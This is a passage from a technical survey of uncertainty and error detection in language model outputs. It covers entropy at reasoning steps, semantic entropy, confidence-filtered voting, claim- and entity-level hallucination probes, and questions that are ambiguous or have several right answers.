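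The words with the highest average entropy were mostly connectives such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", and words that open a step in a derivation, such as "suppose" and "assume". Word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest averages. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens because the choice of token at these points can send the reasoning in different directions.

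They tested this by changing the temperature separately for tokens above the 0.672 entropy threshold (the forking tokens) and tokens below it. Lowering the temperature only at the forking tokens hurt accuracy on AIME much more than lowering it only at the others. Raising it at the other tokens could turn the output into nonsense, while raising it at the forking tokens did far less harm. So sampling needs some randomness at the forking tokens, because always choosing the most probable continuation there loses correct solutions.

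A training experiment supports the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Wang and colleagues applied the training updates only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-32B scored 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025 than when trained on every token, and Qwen3-14B scored 4.8 points higher, while Qwen3-8B performed about the same. Training only on the other 80% made results much worse.

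These experiments show that high-entropy tokens affect whether a model solves the problem, but not that high entropy at a token means an error is coming. In the theatre example, the choice between "20" and "25" is a fork where both branches are good, and the choice between "First" and "We" has high entropy but hardly changes the reasoning that follows. Even "wait" is ambiguous, since it may introduce a correction or a needless second check.

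### Entropy where errors begin

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which a chain first goes wrong. They collected chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on problems from AIME and the easier AMC competition. They split each chain into steps at blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro labelled a step invalid if it introduced an error that prevented a correct final answer, and people checked the labels.

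Mean entropy was much higher at the steps where an error began than at the steps around them. Invalid steps also had higher entropy than valid ones overall. More than 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the chain. The model then usually continued at length, with steps that followed sensibly from the mistake, such as "340 + 58 = 398". In 43.5% of the chains, only one step was invalid, so a reader who started after it might find nothing wrong.

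Zhu and colleagues also had the model continue the failed chains several more times from the last valid step. In over 20% of these chains, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. Their method, GUARD, is meant to recover such chains during generation. When the first token of a new step has unusually high entropy for that chain, GUARD generates three short continuations: the greedy one, one that starts with "Wait," and one that starts with "Let me reconsider:". It keeps the one with the lowest mean entropy.

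Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, give reasons for caution about interpreting individual entropy spikes. Averaged over many chains on AIME 2025, entropy in correct chains fluctuated at first and then fell steadily towards zero, while in wrong chains it stayed flat and noisy, with occasional spikes. These averages resemble the results of Zhu and colleagues, but single chains followed the pattern less closely. Entropy could be high or low in both correct and wrong chains, words such as "But" and "Wait" were sometimes more common in the correct ones, and some wrong chains were short.

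The two findings are consistent. Because errors are rare, entropy can rise at most errors even if most of its rises occur elsewhere. Suppose a chain has 200 steps and one of them introduces a mistake. A detector that flags 80% of steps that introduce a mistake and 10% of other steps will raise about 20 false alarms per chain, and only about 4% of its flags will be correct. High entropy is therefore better evidence about where to check than about whether the chain is wrong. It suits GUARD because each false alarm adds only a few short continuations.

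The rise in entropy also depends on the model making the mistake itself. When Goel and colleagues planted wrong results in a reasoning model's chains, the corrupted chains had lower maximum entropy than the clean ones. The model hadn't sampled the planted number itself, so there was no choice between tokens where its uncertainty could have appeared.

### Whole-response and answer-span entropy

A monitor that has to give each response one score can average the entropy over the whole response or over the answer span alone. *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) compared these two averages on three small reasoning models that take images as well as text. It used 300 questions each from MathVista (mathematics with diagrams), HallusionBench (misleading images) and MMMU-Pro (university-level subjects).

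In the table, a gap is the mean entropy of wrong responses minus that of right ones, in standard deviations. A positive gap means wrong responses were more uncertain.

| Model | Questions | AUROC, whole response | Gap, whole response | Gap, answer span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | HallusionBench | 0.850 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | MathVista | 0.672 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | MMMU-Pro | 0.649 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
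| Qwen3-VL-8B | HallusionBench | 0.759 | 1.01 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MathVista | 0.639 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMMU-Pro | 0.744 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | HallusionBench | 0.755 | 0.90 | −0.83 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | MathVista | 0.732 | 1.04 | −0.15 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | MMMU-Pro | 0.712 | 0.79 | −0.25 |

Whole-response entropy was higher for wrong responses than for correct ones in all nine cases, by a statistically significant margin each time. Answer-span entropy was significantly higher for wrong responses in only three. For GLM on HallusionBench, it was significantly lower in wrong answers (0.055 bits) than in correct ones (0.096 bits), so a monitor that flagged high entropy would have flagged the correct answers instead.

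The test excludes responses that reached the 8,192-token limit, which removed 125 of the 300 responses by Qwen3-VL-2B on MMMU-Pro. Of those 125, 97 had fallen into repetition. The marking program may also have mismarked some answers, because it compared the last integer in each numerical answer, although some questions asked for decimals.

Whole-response entropy can also miss errors on questions about images. The models' attention to the relevant part of the image fell by 57% to 91% on average as they wrote. GLM answered a question about a map correctly but got a nearly identical question about an altered version wrong, apparently because it relied on what maps usually look like. Its entropy-based confidence was 90.2% for the correct answer and 87.2% for the wrong one, too close to tell them apart.

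### Hard questions and bad chains

Much of the success of whole-response entropy could come from detecting hard questions rather than incorrect chains. Suppose a model writes ten chains for an easy question, all with a mean entropy of 0.3 nats, and nine are correct. It writes ten more for a hard question, all with a mean entropy of 0.6 nats, and three are correct. Pooling the 20 chains gives an AUROC of 0.81. Within each question, every chain has the same entropy, so the AUROC is 0.5.

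A system can use a score of this kind to decide which questions to pass to a person, but not to choose the best of several chains for one question. Gwak and colleagues tested choosing among chains by sampling five for each AIME 2025 problem and keeping one according to a rule. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Chain kept | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
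| Average over all chains | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Lowest entropy | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Fewest sudden changes | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Most uneven overall | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

Keeping the chain with the lowest entropy helped one model, made almost no difference to another, and did worse than a random choice on Qwen3-8B. The last two rules use the pattern of entropy rather than its level. Gwak and colleagues take the mean entropy of each step and rescale these values to run from 0 to 1 within the chain. A sudden change is a jump between neighbouring steps that is more than three standard deviations from the chain's average change, and unevenness is the variance of the rescaled values. On average, entropy in correct chains started high and declined smoothly, which fits both rules.

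These differences are small. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 0.67 to 0.60 is two problems. On HMMT 2025, another competition, keeping the most uneven chain lowered R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score from 0.20 to 0.18.

*Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) also found mean entropy uninformative. In 512 responses sampled from Qwen3-14B for each AIME 2025 problem, neither the mean over all tokens nor the mean over the 0.5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response separated good responses from bad ones. The *sum* over those high-entropy tokens did. The paper treats a higher sum as a sign of better reasoning, which is the reverse of the usual reading of entropy.

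Length explains part of this. The top 0.5% is 25 tokens in a 5,000-token response and 50 in a 10,000-token one, so the sum roughly doubles even if the entropies are similar. Li and colleagues used the sum to choose training examples for Qwen3-8B. Training on the 20% of examples with the highest sums gave an average score of 31.3 on mathematics competitions, compared with 29.1 for the longest 20% and 23.9 for a random 20%. Selecting by length alone therefore gave most of the benefit. The examples were also meant to be correct solutions, so a high sum may identify a correct solution that involved many difficult choices. This doesn't imply that an unchecked answer with a high sum is more likely to be right.

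### Detecting errors with and without reasoning

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues. It compares direct answers with answers after reasoning for small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. Averaged over models and methods, reasoning improved the ranking of right and wrong answers by 4.5% on TriviaQA and 33% on GSM8K, but worsened it by 2.1% on HumanEval's programming problems.

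The table shows AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B, first for direct answers and then with reasoning. Deg is a score based on how much the sampled responses differ.

| Score | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.694 → 0.672 | 0.376 → 0.657 | 0.552 → 0.490 |
| Sequence probability | 0.676 → 0.692 | 0.473 → 0.708 | 0.561 → 0.572 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 → 0.806 | 0.459 → 0.742 | 0.531 → 0.501 |
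| Deg | 0.699 → 0.844 | 0.457 → 0.884 | 0.546 → 0.603 |

The GSM8K column exaggerates the benefit. Judging from other figures in the paper, Qwen3-1.7B got only about 2% of these problems right when it had to answer immediately, and about 70% with reasoning. With so few right answers to rank, the first AUROC in each pair is unreliable. The 33% average is also a problem because it includes two other measures that tend to rise whenever a model gets more questions right. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and most of the changes there are within the margin of error.

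On TriviaQA, the fairest comparison, the two scores based on several samples improved considerably while mean token entropy became slightly worse, which largely removes the contradiction. Across all the models and datasets, methods that compare samples gained 16% in ranking and methods that use a single response gained 9.5%. In further tests on factual questions and summaries, Cheng and colleagues also found that reasoning did less damage to methods that compare responses than to those that use internal signals or ask the model to judge itself. With reasoning, the more elaborate detectors lost their usual advantage over perplexity.

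This fits the split in the entropy over answers. Reasoning moves the model's uncertainty from the answer tokens to the choice of chain, where repeated sampling can still measure it. But agreement between chains can't reveal a mistake that every chain repeats, and the share of chains that agree isn't necessarily a calibrated probability, as the underconfidence of base models on GSM8K showed.

### Filtering chains by local confidence

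Systems that sample many chains usually return the commonest answer, which gives a careless chain the same vote as a careful one. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) introduced DeepConf, which uses token probabilities to discard or down-weight some of the votes. Its "token confidence" isn't the largest probability in the distribution. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) gives the formula. The method takes the $n$ largest probabilities in the distribution, written $p_t^{(1)}$ to $p_t^{(n)}$, and averages their negative logarithms:

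$$\text{score}_t=-\frac{\ln p_t^{(1)}+\ln p_t^{(2)}+\dots+\ln p_t^{(n)}}{n}$$

The score is high when one token dominates, because the other top tokens then have tiny probabilities. With $n=3$, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11.

DeepConf averages this score over groups of neighbouring tokens as well as over the whole chain, because the whole-chain average can hide a short stretch of low confidence. Suppose a 10,000-token chain scores 3.0 everywhere except in one 500-token stretch, where it scores 1.0. The average is 2.90 for the whole chain, but 2.51 for a group of 2,048 tokens that contains the stretch. DeepConf can rank chains by their lowest group, by the average of their lowest 10% of groups, or by their final part. It can also stop a low-scoring chain early, because group scores are available before the chain ends.

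The scores then affect the vote. Suppose six chains answer 398 with a score of 1.8 each, and four answer 408 with a score of 3.0 each. A plain vote gives 398. Weighting each vote by its score gives 10.8 for 398 and 12.0 for 408, so 408 wins. Keeping only the four most confident chains also gives 408. If 398 had been correct, either rule would have replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

The benefit of filtering seems to depend on the number of chains. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested such rules with 128 chains per question. They changed the result of a plain vote only marginally, except when the filter kept just 10% of the chains. That left about 13 votes, compared with about 51 in the original experiments, which used 512 chains. The paper attributes the weaker results of strict filtering to this difference rather than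 to the idea itself. Filtering also can't change much when a large majority of the chains already agree, because the same answer still wins after some are removed.

### The same answer from different steps

Agreement is easy to measure in mathematics. A program extracts the final number from each chain, treats "408" and "408 seats" as the same answer, and counts how often each answer occurs. It needs rules for equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5, but it doesn't need an NLI model to compare the reasoning. Agreement is also fairly strong evidence that the answer is correct, because two unrelated mistakes seldom produce the same number, whereas wrong chains often agree by chance when there are only four option letters.

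But extraction discards everything before the answer. A chain that calculates 17 × 20 as 350 and 17 × 4 as 58 also arrives at 408, because the two errors cancel. It joins the same cluster as the correct chains and raises the measured agreement. A benchmark that compares only final answers marks it as correct, so giving this chain a high uncertainty score would lower a detector's AUROC even though the reasoning is wrong.

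*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) describes a way to examine the steps as well. A model writes 16 chains for each problem, and the method pools all the chains from a benchmark and ranks them by the model's confidence. GPT-4o-mini then grades the reasoning in a sample of the most confident chains against a rubric. A model scores high only if the chains it is most confident in are also well reasoned. GPT-4o-mini is itself a language model and may overlook a faulty step too.

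## Free-form answers: many claims and many acceptable responses

A long reply can mix true and false claims, and checking each claim separately deals with this. Good replies to the same request can also differ a great deal, which can keep entropy high even when nothing in the text is wrong. Checking claims separately helps much less with this second problem.

### One doubtful date in 200 tokens

Suppose a model writes a 200-token biography of a little-known chemist. Every token has an entropy of 0.2 nats except the year in which she joined a university, which has 2.0. The mean is

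$$\frac{199\times 0.2+2.0}{200}=0.209$$

compared with 0.200 if the year had been as certain as everything else. A slightly more varied prose style, with 0.21 nats at every token, would give a higher mean without a single doubtful fact.

Maximum entropy avoids this dilution but becomes less reliable as answers get longer. If 1% of tokens are harmless choices of style or order with an entropy above 2.0, a 20-token answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a 200-token answer has an 87% chance. The maximum in a 200-token answer will therefore often fall on one of these choices rather than on the date.

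It is also unclear what a single score for the whole text should predict. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write 21 short biographies and found that 45 of the 150 claims in them, or 30%, were false. Each biography had about seven claims on average, so if errors were independent, only about 8% of the biographies would contain none. If one false claim made a biography wrong, nearly every biography would count as wrong, and readers couldn't tell from the label which claims to doubt.

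### Why resampling a paragraph measures the choice of facts

Semantic entropy over whole paragraphs mostly measures variation in which facts the model includes. Suppose the model can reliably state ten facts about the chemist and includes five of them, chosen at random, in each paragraph. There are 252 possible selections, and ten samples will all differ 83% of the time. Paragraphs with different selections don't entail each other, so each sample then forms its own cluster and the discrete score reaches its cap of 2.30 nats, even though every sentence is true.

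Resampling one sentence at a time, with the earlier text held fixed, has the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the new sentences often cover a different aspect of the person's life, such as family in one sample and profession in the next. Clustering by meaning can't remove this variation because the sentences do differ in meaning.

### Turning claims back into questions

The solution in the *Nature* paper is to fix the topic before resampling:

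1. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer, in two batches of three.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The prompt includes the text that came before the claim.
4. The three new answers and the original claim go into clusters, and the method computes discrete semantic entropy over these four items.
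5. The average over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

For the claim that the chemist joined the University of Leeds in 1931, a question about the year might produce the answers 1931, 1928 and 1934. Together with the original claim, these form clusters of two, one and one, with an entropy of 1.04 nats. A question about which university she joined might produce Leeds every time, for an entropy of zero. If only one of the six questions asks about the year and the other five score zero, the claim's average is 0.17 nats, so some of the dilution returns. Farquhar and colleagues consider badly targeted questions the main source of errors in the procedure. They ask for two batches of questions because a single batch sometimes missed obvious parts of a claim.

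Including the original claim makes the score depend on what the reader sees. If all three new answers were 1928, their entropy would be zero, but adding the original 1931 raises it to 0.56 nats. Refusals need a separate rule because three replies of "unknown" would otherwise count as agreement. When more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not provided", the method sets the uncertainty to its maximum.

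The clustering test is also looser than in the experiments on single sentences. Two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would group "1998" with "1 October 1998", which the stricter test separated for the BSkyB question.

When the earlier text stays in the prompt, a mistake in it could make later mistakes look stable. If the paragraph has already called the chemist a botanist, all the new answers about her department may be "botany". A wrong intermediate result has the same effect in a chain of reasoning.

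### The biography test

The 21 people all had Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage, which made errors likely. The biographies averaged 442 characters. Farquhar and colleagues labelled all 150 claims by hand and compared discrete semantic entropy with two other scores. One asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, and the other was a version of P(True) that showed GPT-4 the new answers before asking about the original one. GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available, so the researchers ran the P(True) prompt ten times and used the share of "yes" replies.

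Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than both. It also gave the best accuracy on the remaining claims until the system had rejected the most uncertain 20%, after which P(True) was slightly more accurate.

The test has only 150 claims, 45 of them false. An AUROC near 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.04 even if the claims were independent, which claims about the same person are not. The researchers couldn't compute string entropy without token probabilities, so the result doesn't show whether this procedure beats token-based scores that need less computation. The procedure needs 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the whole test, in addition to the calls that extract claims, write questions and compare answers.

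### Scoring entities as the model writes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, score entities, which are smaller units than claims. An entity is a name, date, place, citation or similar item that occupies a specific run of tokens. A detector can score an entity as soon as it appears, whereas extracting a claim usually means waiting for the end of the sentence.

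Their detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state $h_i$ at token $i$ and estimates the probability that the token belongs to a fabricated entity:

$$p_i=\sigma(w^\top h_i+b)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The entity's score is the highest $p_i$ among its tokens. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last digits, so averaging over the phrase would weaken the signal. A stronger version also trains a LoRA add-on to the model, which can slightly change the text the model writes.

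To label the training and test data, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and marked each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The main probes were trained on about 25,000 responses from five models. The table shows AUROC for detecting fabricated entities in long answers to prompts from LongFact, which asks for detailed factual answers on many topics, and HealthBench, which contains medical prompts not used in training.

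| Model and prompts | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, LongFact | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HealthBench | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LongFact | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, HealthBench | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |

A version of semantic entropy adapted to long text did no better than token entropy. The token entropy score was the maximum within each entity, so the surrounding text couldn't dilute it, yet its AUROC was still only 0.65 to 0.74. Entropy in long text therefore has a problem besides dilution, likely that many different names can correctly fill the same place. After "Her students included", the model may spread its probability over several people who were her students. Claim-conditioned probability is designed to discount some of these alternatives,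 but it does so only when the NLI model labels them as neutral.

On LongFact with the 70B model, the LoRA probe detected 72% of fabricated entities, compared with 39% for semantic entropy and 30% for token entropy, when each method's threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of supported entities. In a reply with 32 supported entities and 8 fabricated ones, the probe would flag about 6 of the fabricated entities and 3 of the supported ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use.

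The comparison also favours the probes, which learned from thousands of labelled examples while the entropy scores used none. The same procedure labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe can score higher by learning how the procedure labels, including its mistakes. A human checker agreed with the labels on 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers inserted known errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages, the procedure caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It also labelled entities with too little information as fabricated, so it could mark an obscure but true detail as an error.

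Probes trained on one model worked almost as well on another model's text as on their own model's text, with an AUROC usually within 0.02 to 0.04. They probably detect something more general than the writing model's own uncertainty. However, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text.

Some false statements contain no fabricated entity. For example, "Einstein supervised Bohr's doctorate" misstates the relation between two real people. Obeso and colleagues did not design the detector for such statements, although the labelling procedure sometimes marks a whole phrase in these cases.

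### When different answers are all right

"Name a Nobel laureate in physics" has more than 200 right answers. Suppose a model answers Einstein with probability 0.4, Curie 0.3, Feynman 0.2 and Bohr 0.1. All four answers are right, but the semantic entropy is 1.28 nats, higher than the 1.03 nats of the model that was uncertain about the capital of Kazakhstan. Grouping the answers by meaning doesn't lower the entropy, because each names a different person.

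The question "When did *The Office* end?" has two correct answers, 2003 for the British series and 2013 for the American one. A model that knows both dates and gives each half the time has a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats. The model could reduce this entropy by asking which series the user means, not by learning more about television.

A request for a poem about rain is the extreme case. Ten samples will almost certainly be ten different poems, so discrete semantic entropy will be 2.30 nats whether the poems are good or bad. Extracting claims doesn't help, because a poem may contain no claims that could be false.

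### A controlled test of three sources of uncertainty

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, compared these causes of uncertainty using matched questions. They started from MAQA, a dataset of questions with several right answers, and used GPT-5 to write three versions of each question. One version has a single right answer. Another accepts any one of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third removes a detail from the single-answer version so that it can't be answered without clarification. People checked and corrected the questions, which left 539 sets of three.

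The researchers tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1). The table shows the prediction–rejection ratio, averaged over the models, for five of the methods. Semantic density is a sampling method that uses both probabilities and meaning, and stated confidence comes from asking the model how sure it is.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
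|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| String entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods did worse when uncertainty came from something other than missing knowledge. String entropy and semantic entropy had nearly the same results, so grouping answers by meaning did almost nothing to prevent the decline. The performance of stated confidence fell the most when several answers were right, although it changed little for GPT-4.1 and dropped sharply for Llama 3.3 70B.

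Comparing questions with one right answer to questions with several is the cleanest test, because the models were about equally accurate on both. If a question has $N$ equally likely right answers, each has a probability of $1/N$ and a negative log-probability of $\ln N$. That is 0.69 nats for naming one of two Civil War factions and 3.40 for naming one of thirty desert animals. As with wording, the uncertainty signal suffers because questions differ, here in how many right answers they have, so a correct answer about desert animals can look more doubtful than a wrong answer about the Civil War.

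Ambiguous questions had the opposite effect. The models almost never asked what the user meant. They chose one reading and answered it, often consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. Goloburda and colleagues counted a reply to an ambiguous question as right only if it asked for clarification, so adding these questions added many errors. That alone can change the prediction–rejection ratio, which makes the drop in that column harder to interpret than the drop for questions with several right answers.

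### Error as distance from the right distribution

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that the problem can't be solved with the model's distribution over answers alone. They assume that each question has a true distribution $p^*$ over meanings and compare it with the model's distribution $p$:

$$-\sum_k p^*_k\ln p_k=H(p^*)+\sum_k p^*_k\ln\frac{p^*_k}{p_k}$$

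The left side is the total uncertainty. $H(p^*)$ is the entropy that would remain even for a perfect model, and the last sum, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, represents missing knowledge.

If a question has only one right answer, $H(p^*)$ is zero and the divergence is the negative log-probability of that answer. High entropy then guarantees a large divergence, because no answer, including the right one, has a high probability. Low entropy usually goes with a small divergence if the model is right on most questions where it is confident. This explains why entropy works fairly well on ordinary trivia.

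The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several right answers. Suppose the model gives the same four probabilities, Einstein 0.4, Curie 0.3, Feynman 0.2 and Bohr 0.1, for two different questions. The first asks for any Nobel laureate in physics, and the true distribution matches the model's, so the divergence is zero. The second asks who published the 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which was Bohr, so the divergence is $-\ln 0.1=2.30$ nats. Any score computed only from the four probabilities is the same in both cases. Tomov and colleagues prove that for every predicted distribution $p$, some true distribution makes the divergence zero and another makes it at least $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of possible answers.

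Disagreement between models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three models are asked to name one component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen), and each puts all its probability on a different one. The mutual information between model and answer is then at its maximum, but the models' average prediction gives each component a probability of one third, which may be exactly right.

To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues estimated $p^*$ by counting how often each right answer occurs together with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia, using an entailment model to check that the text stated the fact. This produced 468 questions based on MAQA and 2,553 based on AmbigQA. The table gives the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the larger divergence. Each range covers six models. As with AUROC, random guessing gives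 0.5.

| Method | TriviaQA, one right answer | MAQA questions | AmbigQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

On the questions with the most evenly spread right answers, many scores pointed the wrong way, with higher uncertainty for smaller divergences.

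These results look much worse than those of Goloburda and colleagues, partly because the two papers define error differently. In the Wikipedia counts, heat, fuel and oxygen have shares of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. A model that answers "heat" with probability 0.98 and gives the others 0.01 each has an entropy of only 0.11 nats, but its divergence is 1.91. It is badly wrong by this measure, but it would give a right answer every time, and Goloburda and colleagues would mark it correct. The near-random figures therefore show that entropy can't predict how far a model is from the reference distribution, but it may still predict whether the user will get a wrong answer.

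The reference distribution is also open to doubt. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions, so the choice of Wikipedia probably matters little. The larger assumption is that a perfect model would name each answer as often as the training text does. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown language models approach this distribution even with unlimited data. It is also an odd standard for some questions, such as their example about medication for type 2 diabetes, because the drug a patient should take doesn't depend on how often Wikipedia mentions it.

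### Separating ambiguity from missing knowledge

If the model's answers can't separate missing knowledge from legitimate variety, a method needs information from elsewhere. One approach asks a model to clarify the question in several ways, answers each clarified version, and measures how much the clarification $C$ affects the answer $Y$:

$$H(Y\mid x)-\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H(Y\mid x,c)\big]$$

For a model that always gives the correct end date when asked about a specific version of *The Office*, this is 0.69 nats minus zero, so all of its uncertainty comes from the ambiguity of the question.

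*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) shows how missing knowledge can distort this estimate. If the model knows only the American date and gives 2013 for both series, the difference is zero and the question looks clear. A clear question can also look ambiguous if two clarifications with the same meaning lead the model to different answers because they are worded differently.

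Their method computes semantic entropy over the clarifications, without answering the clarified questions. Another prompt can estimate how likely each reading is, which helps with a question like "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", where most people mean the American bill.

Nahum and colleagues prove that the two approaches give the same result if every reading of a question has exactly one answer and no two readings share an answer. Both conditions fail easily. "What is the tallest building in the world?" can have the same answer whether height is measured to the highest occupied floor or to the tip of the spire. "Name a Nobel laureate in physics" has one reading but many answers, and they explicitly exclude such questions.

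The tests covered ambiguous trivia, questions about images and requests for database queries. The new method's average AUROC for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones was 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. On trivia with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the older approach was slightly ahead, 0.720 to 0.715. The new method used between a quarter and a twenty-sixth as many output tokens, which is a more convincing advantage than its gain in AUROC. Its ambiguity scores also tended to correlate less with the estimates of missing knowledge.

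Some missing knowledge still affects the result, because a model that has never encountered the British series won't suggest it as a possible reading, and the question will look clear. An AUROC of 0.633 is also a weak basis for deciding when to interrupt a user.

Another approach replaces the true distribution with an idealised copy of the model. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, split total uncertainty in the same way as Tomov and colleagues, but at each token instead of over whole answers. For the true distribution, they substitute the same model with the best possible prompt. Nobody can find that prompt, but they prove a limit on the divergence:

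$$\text{KL}\le 2\,\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert h^*_t-h_t\rVert$$

Here $h_t$ is the final hidden state without the ideal prompt, $h^*_t$ is the final hidden state with it, and $W$ is the matrix that turns a hidden state into logits.

The ideal hidden state is unknown too, so the method estimates the gap from three directions in the model's internal activations. For questions about a supplied passage, these directions are meant to represent relying on the passage, understanding it and answering honestly. The method needs only a small set of labelled examples to find them. Bakman and colleagues report improvements of up to 13 points in the prediction–rejection ratio, with very little extra computation.

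The method depends on strong assumptions. The ideal prompt is one fixed text for all questions, so it can't supply every fact the model never learned, and the idealised copy would lack much of the same knowledge as the original. This matters less when the passage contains the answer, as it did in the experiments. A small gap guarantees a small divergence, but a large gap doesn't guarantee a large one, because it may come from differences that hardly affect the next token. The choice of three directions is a hypothesis about where models fall short and doesn't follow from the proof.

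Tomov and colleagues also tested iterative prompting, a 2024 method designed for questions with several answers. The method assumes that misleading text in the prompt sways a model more when the model lacks knowledge. It scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on the MAQA questions, and other research on conflicts between prompts and stored knowledge casts doubt on the assumption.

### Errors without a reference answer

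When a question has no single reference answer, which model or method looks best can depend on how errors are defined. For example, if a user asks "When did *The Office* end?", the answer "2013" is correct for the US series but wrong if the user meant the British one. It also counts as an error under a rule that requires a clarifying question.

Evaluators can check each claim in a long factual answer against evidence, but a claim without evidence isn't necessarily false. Checking claims also misses omissions. For example, advice about a persistent cough could contain only true statements but leave out the symptoms that require urgent care. Entity probes and claim-level semantic entropy would miss this omission because they score only what the answer contains.

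A program can check whether a poem meets some requirements, such as having fourteen lines, and readers can say which of two poems they prefer, though they may disagree. Researchers could test whether entropy predicts either result. Without such a requirement or judgement, entropy measures only how many different poems the model might have written.

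## Comparing the signals across task formats

If a score has an AUROC of 0.80 on a multiple-choice exam and 0.65 on biographies, the gap could come from the form of the answer, but also from differences in subject, error rate or marking. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) removed much of this confusion by asking the same models the same questions in two ways. The study tested 12 open vision-language models (2 to 72 billion parameters), which answer questions about images in text.

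### The same questions at two lengths

MM-Vet is a set of 218 questions about images. The prompt asked the models for only the final answer in one run and for a detailed, thorough answer in another. GPT-4o marked each reply right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. Accuracy was 55.4% for the concise replies and 54.6% for the detailed ones, so the share of errors that the uncertainty scores could detect was about the same in both runs.

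| Score | AUROC, concise answers | AUROC, detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Abstention | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Maximum entropy lost 0.17, probably because a long reply contains more harmless high-entropy tokens. If errors are acceptable in 20% of replies, a system using this score could answer 38% of the concise questions but only 6% of the detailed ones.

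P(True) showed the opposite pattern. Seifi and colleagues suggest that the model can judge a full reply more easily because a one-word answer gives it too little to check. The abstention score uses a separate prompt that lets the model reply "unknown" and flags any question where it does. Asking for a detailed answer instead of a concise one reduced the abstention rate from 16.8% to 3.3%.

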